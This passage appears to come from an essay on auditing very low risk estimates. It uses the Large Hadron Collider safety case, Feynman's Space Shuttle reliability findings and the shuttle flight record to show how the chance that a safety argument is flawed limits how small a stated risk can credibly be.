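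*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) raises the same doubt about the Large Hadron Collider. It reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster there. If the argument for that figure had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the overall probability could stay below 10^−40 only if the probability of disaster given a flawed argument were below 10^−36.

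*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, responds to the objection that such probabilities are too uncertain to use. It argues that risk managers routinely have to work with rough and disputed figures because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to make an estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate precise.

A second, independent argument for safety is more useful than a more precise version of the first. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, provided the flaws are independent. Two arguments that use the same theory can fail together. The 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider therefore used a series of arguments, each covering the case where the previous one failed. Theory predicts that any black holes would evaporate.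 If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, which would make it easier to rule them out using cosmic-ray evidence. If they were both stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

Correcting a flawed safety argument doesn't always overturn its conclusion. An earlier collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed that its safety case had treated the Earth's survival as stronger evidence than it was. After correcting the flaw, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

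### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle is a rare case in which very different estimates can be compared with a substantial flight record. After Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he noted, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

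By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003.

| Stated chance of loss | Expected losses in 135 flights | Error ratio | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00135 | about 1,500 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 1.5 | 39% |

The record refutes the managers' figure and is compatible with the engineers' figure of 1 in 100. It does not confirm the engineers' figure precisely, because two losses in 135 independent flights are consistent with any constant rate from about 1 in 380 to 1 in 22.

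The 24 successful flights before Challenger could not have supported the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 either, because they put the upper 95 percent bound on the risk of loss at about 12 percent per flight. Feynman also pointed out that if the risk were 1 in 100,000, an enormous number of tests would produce only perfect flights.

But there was other evidence. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, whose job was to protect the public during launches, had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. This record helps with the hardest term in Ord and colleagues' formula. Suppose an auditor in 1985 gave the managers' calculation a 90 percent chance of being sound and assumed a loss rate of 1 in 50 if it wasn't. The combined estimate would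 have been

0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002

or 1 in 500, about 200 times the managers' figure. The auditor would not have needed a precise flaw probability to see that 1 in 100,000 was indefensible.

Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and these near misses were also a warning. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode, so any erosion showed that the system was behaving in a way nobody understood. The officials also relied on a curve fitted to past erosion, although some of the data were twice as high as the curve predicted.

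Later analysts used what the accidents had revealed to recalculate the risk of a loss on the shuttle's first flight. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report an estimate of 1 in 12. Predictions made without that hindsight had ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000. If 1 in 12 is right, even the engineers were too optimistic about the early shuttle, and if the risk also stayed about the same, NASA had only a 12 percent chance of completing 24 flights without a loss.

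Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the risk fell by almost a factor of ten over the whole programme, with little improvement in the first 25 flights and most of the reduction after the accidents. The record of two losses in 135 flights is therefore an average over vehicles with very different risks. In 2009, Hamlin and colleagues calculated a risk of 1 in 85 and noted that it agreed with the two losses in the first 129 flights. This agreement is only a weak test of the calculation, because the analysts already knew about both accidents.

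Benjamin and colleagues suggest using such histories to correct new calculations. They estimate that just before the Challenger flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time. For nuclear reactors, they put the ratio at four to ten. A major study had predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, but three accidents occurred in about 15,000 reactor-years. The reactor evidence is limited, because there would still have been a 4 percent chance of three or more accidents if the prediction had been right.

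Multiplying a calculated risk by five or ten is reasonable when the new system and its analysis resemble the old ones. It would not have been enough to correct the managers' estimate, which was too low by a factor of more than 1,000. It is even less suitable for a calculated probability of one in a billion, because a smaller calculated number does not by itself make a missing failure route or a wrong assumption less likely. For such claims, the auditor should add a separate allowance for a flawed calculation, as Ord and colleagues propose, and show how the result changes across that allowance's plausible range.
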